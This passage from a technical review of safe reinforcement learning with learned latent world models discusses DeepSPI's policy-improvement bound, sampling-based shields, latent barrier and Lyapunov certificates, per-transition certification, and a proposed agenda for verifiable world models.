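for every state and action that the old policy could take, and it may not introduce other actions. In finite environments, repeatedly choosing the best policy within this neighbourhood never lowers the value and converges to an optimal policy.

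That result assumes that the agent knows how good each action really is. When the estimates come from a latent model, its errors matter too. Let D be the largest ratio of new to old action probabilities, and let N be the average episode length under the old policy. If D is below 1/γ and φ stays fixed during the update, then

real improvement ≥ improvement in the latent model − ζ,

ζ = N · (L_R / γ + K_V · L_P) · [1 / (1/D − γ) + 1 / (1 − γ)].

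The theorem also requires γ > ½ and sufficiently smooth latent transitions. It is useful mainly because both losses are averages over the old policy's data, so the agent can calculate ζ before it tries the new policy.

Each action can be up to D times as likely as before, so a sequence of t actions can be up to D^t times as likely. The old data may therefore understate an error at step t by a factor of up to D^t, while discounting multiplies the error's effect by γ^t. The sum of (γD)^t over all steps is finite only if γD is below 1, so D must be below 1/γ.

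With γ = 0.99, D must be below 1.0101. Raising the probability of an action from 1% to 50% then takes at least 390 updates. The loss also has to be very small. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, K_V is 1, episodes last 200 steps and D is 1.005. Even without any reward error, a transition loss of 0.001 gives ζ ≈ 60. To guarantee that the real improvement is at most 0.1 less than predicted, the transition loss would have to be below 0.0000017. The lowest estimated transition loss for the WAE-MDPs selected for verification was 0.13.

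"Safe" here means that the expected return does not fall by more than a known amount. A new policy can have a higher return and still crash more often, unless the reward encodes the safety property.

Another theorem shows that if φ maps two states to nearby codes, they also have similar values under the new policy, with a probability that approaches 1 as the losses approach zero. Unlike the earlier bound for individual states, this bound does not divide by the probability of a single state, so it remains meaningful in continuous spaces.

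### From the theorem to Atari

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that removes the incentive to move action probabilities outside a chosen range. DeepSPI subtracts the model errors from the estimated advantage of each action before PPO applies its limit. Simply adding the two model losses to PPO would not keep the policy in the neighbourhood, because the losses also change φ, and changing the code of a state changes the policy's actions there.

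PPO only approximates the theory, because it discourages large changes but does not prevent them. A common setting allows ratios up to 1.1, and the improvement theorem would then require a γ below 0.91.

The shared-code problem also occurs in a small maze. PPO gave the two critical cells almost the same representation and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI learned to distinguish them and reached about 8.

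Delgrange and colleagues then compared DeepSPI with PPO and with PPO plus the DeepMDP losses on 57 Atari games, adding randomness by repeating the previous action with probability 0.3. DeepSPI had better aggregate scores than both and lower transition losses than the DeepMDP version. This is good evidence that the combined objective helps learning, but the policies still learned from real game steps. In a variant called DreamSPI, the policy learned from trajectories generated by the model, which is the use that the improvement theorem covers. DreamSPI made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the other methods.

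The experiments measured returns and losses, not safety properties. Like a DeepMDP, each Atari model has a continuous latent space, so a model checker could not process it. Delgrange and colleagues suggest formal methods as future work.

### Shields that sample imagined futures

Other researchers use learned models to check an agent's actions while it runs. A shield is a filter that replaces an action if it might violate a safety specification. Classical shields can give formal guarantees, but they need a model of the environment's safety-relevant behaviour in advance.

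*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) replaces this model with one learned by Dreamer, an agent that trains on trajectories generated in a latent space, and adds a classifier that predicts whether a latent state is unsafe. Before each action, the shield samples a fixed number of possible futures up to a fixed horizon. If too many contain an unsafe state, it tries other actions, and if none seems safe, the agent acts at random. The shield stays off early in training because an untrained classifier could label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring.

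He and colleagues report fewer violations during training and test performance comparable to that of earlier shields, but state that the method loses the formal guarantees. The shield checks only a sample of the model's predictions. If the risk of a violation under the model is 5%, for instance, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 sampled futures contains one. No theorem connects the model's risk to the real risk. Later research, including *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), tries to recover a guarantee for approximate models.

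*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robot policies, describes two related methods. Nakamura and colleagues compute the set of latent states from which failure is still avoidable and override actions that would leave it. Nath and colleagues add margins for errors in the dynamics model and the safety classifier. They obtain these margins by conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to bound later errors with a chosen probability. The bound requires later cases to come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Training a policy against a verifier breaks this condition, as Wan and colleagues note. A policy change undermines the losses in Deep SPI in a similar way.

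### Certificates that carry over to every state

The survey also points to a stronger result. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, study when a proof about a latent system also holds for the original. They consider deterministic systems with continuous latent spaces. Let f(x) be the next real state under the controller and f̄(z) the next latent state. The systems are approximately conjugate, with error η, if

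‖φ(f(x)) − f̄(φ(x))‖ ≤ η

for every state x in a given region. Encoding the real next state must therefore give almost the same result as letting the latent model predict it.

A barrier function is a certificate that a system never leaves a safe set. Suppose two vehicles must keep their distance, and the latent state includes that distance. The latent controller ensures that whenever the distance is at least 0.45 metres, the predicted next distance is at least 0.50. If the prediction is never off by more than 0.05, the real next distance is at least 0.45. The same argument applies at every later step, so vehicles that start at least 0.45 metres apart never collide. The encoder must also never map an unsafe state to a code in the safe set, which resembles the earlier requirement that codes preserve labels.

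Lutkus and colleagues prove a similar result for Lyapunov functions. When such a function decreases along a system's path, the system is approaching a target. If the latent model is imperfect, the function still decreases, but only to a level proportional to the model's error. They apply the theory to stabilizing a cart-pole and to avoiding collisions between two vehicles.

This guarantee has no factor for episode length and covers every state in the region. However, η is a worst-case error. For a deterministic system, it is DeepMDP's global transition loss restricted to the region. Samples alone cannot establish a worst-case error in a continuous space, so an operator also needs a limit on how quickly the error can change as the state changes, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

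### Certifying one transition at a time

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which parts of its environment an agent understands. They infer the agent's implicit estimate of a transition probability from its choices alone.

For a transition with probability p, the test lets the agent choose between making the transition happen exactly r times in n attempts and making it happen exactly r + 1 times. The agent's first action reveals which goal it pursues. An optimal agent prefers the lower number if p is below (r + 1)/(n + 1). If p is 0.73 and n is 9, it first prefers the lower number at r = 7. The estimate is then 7.5/10 = 0.75. With n = 9, the error for an optimal agent is never more than 0.05.

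If the agent's success probability on these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, with δ below ½, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ · p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reached both on nearly optimal paths. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

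The certificate shows that the agent's behaviour reflects an accurate estimate of one transition. It does not give the probability that a whole run is safe. It also requires finite states, a deterministic policy and the true value of p, or a reliable estimate, for comparison. Someone who knows p for every transition could run a model checker on the real system, so the method is most useful where a few critical transitions can be measured separately. Lu and colleagues also prove that outside the certified transitions, behaviour alone cannot show whether the agent's estimates are accurate, because a wrong model may explain the same choices.

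### A proposal for verifiable world models

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes combining learning and verification in one continuous process. The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. It has four parts:

- deriving rewards from formal specifications
- running a verifier throughout training
- updating estimates of the model's error as the policy changes
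- letting a language model write new models and specifications when the environment changes.

In the paper's example, a delivery robot finds a warehouse shortcut that is safe according to its model. The robot has never seen the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. If a corridor is later blocked, the language model would write a new description of the warehouse as a PRISM or Storm program. The model checker would report any errors, and the language model would revise the program.

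Delgrange cites VAE-MDPs, WAE-MDPs, Deep SPI and work on composing policies as evidence of feasibility. These show that agents can learn discrete models with measurable errors and can perform well with restricted updates, but they do not demonstrate the proposed combination. Delgrange describes current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static, and notes that the recent theory of safe policy improvement still lacks practical algorithms that use the model to act.

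A proof about a program the language model generates applies to the real warehouse only if the program describes the warehouse accurately. The proposal aims to derive new policies after a few interactions, but measuring the local losses takes tens of thousands of samples. Each substantially revised program would also need its own measurement.
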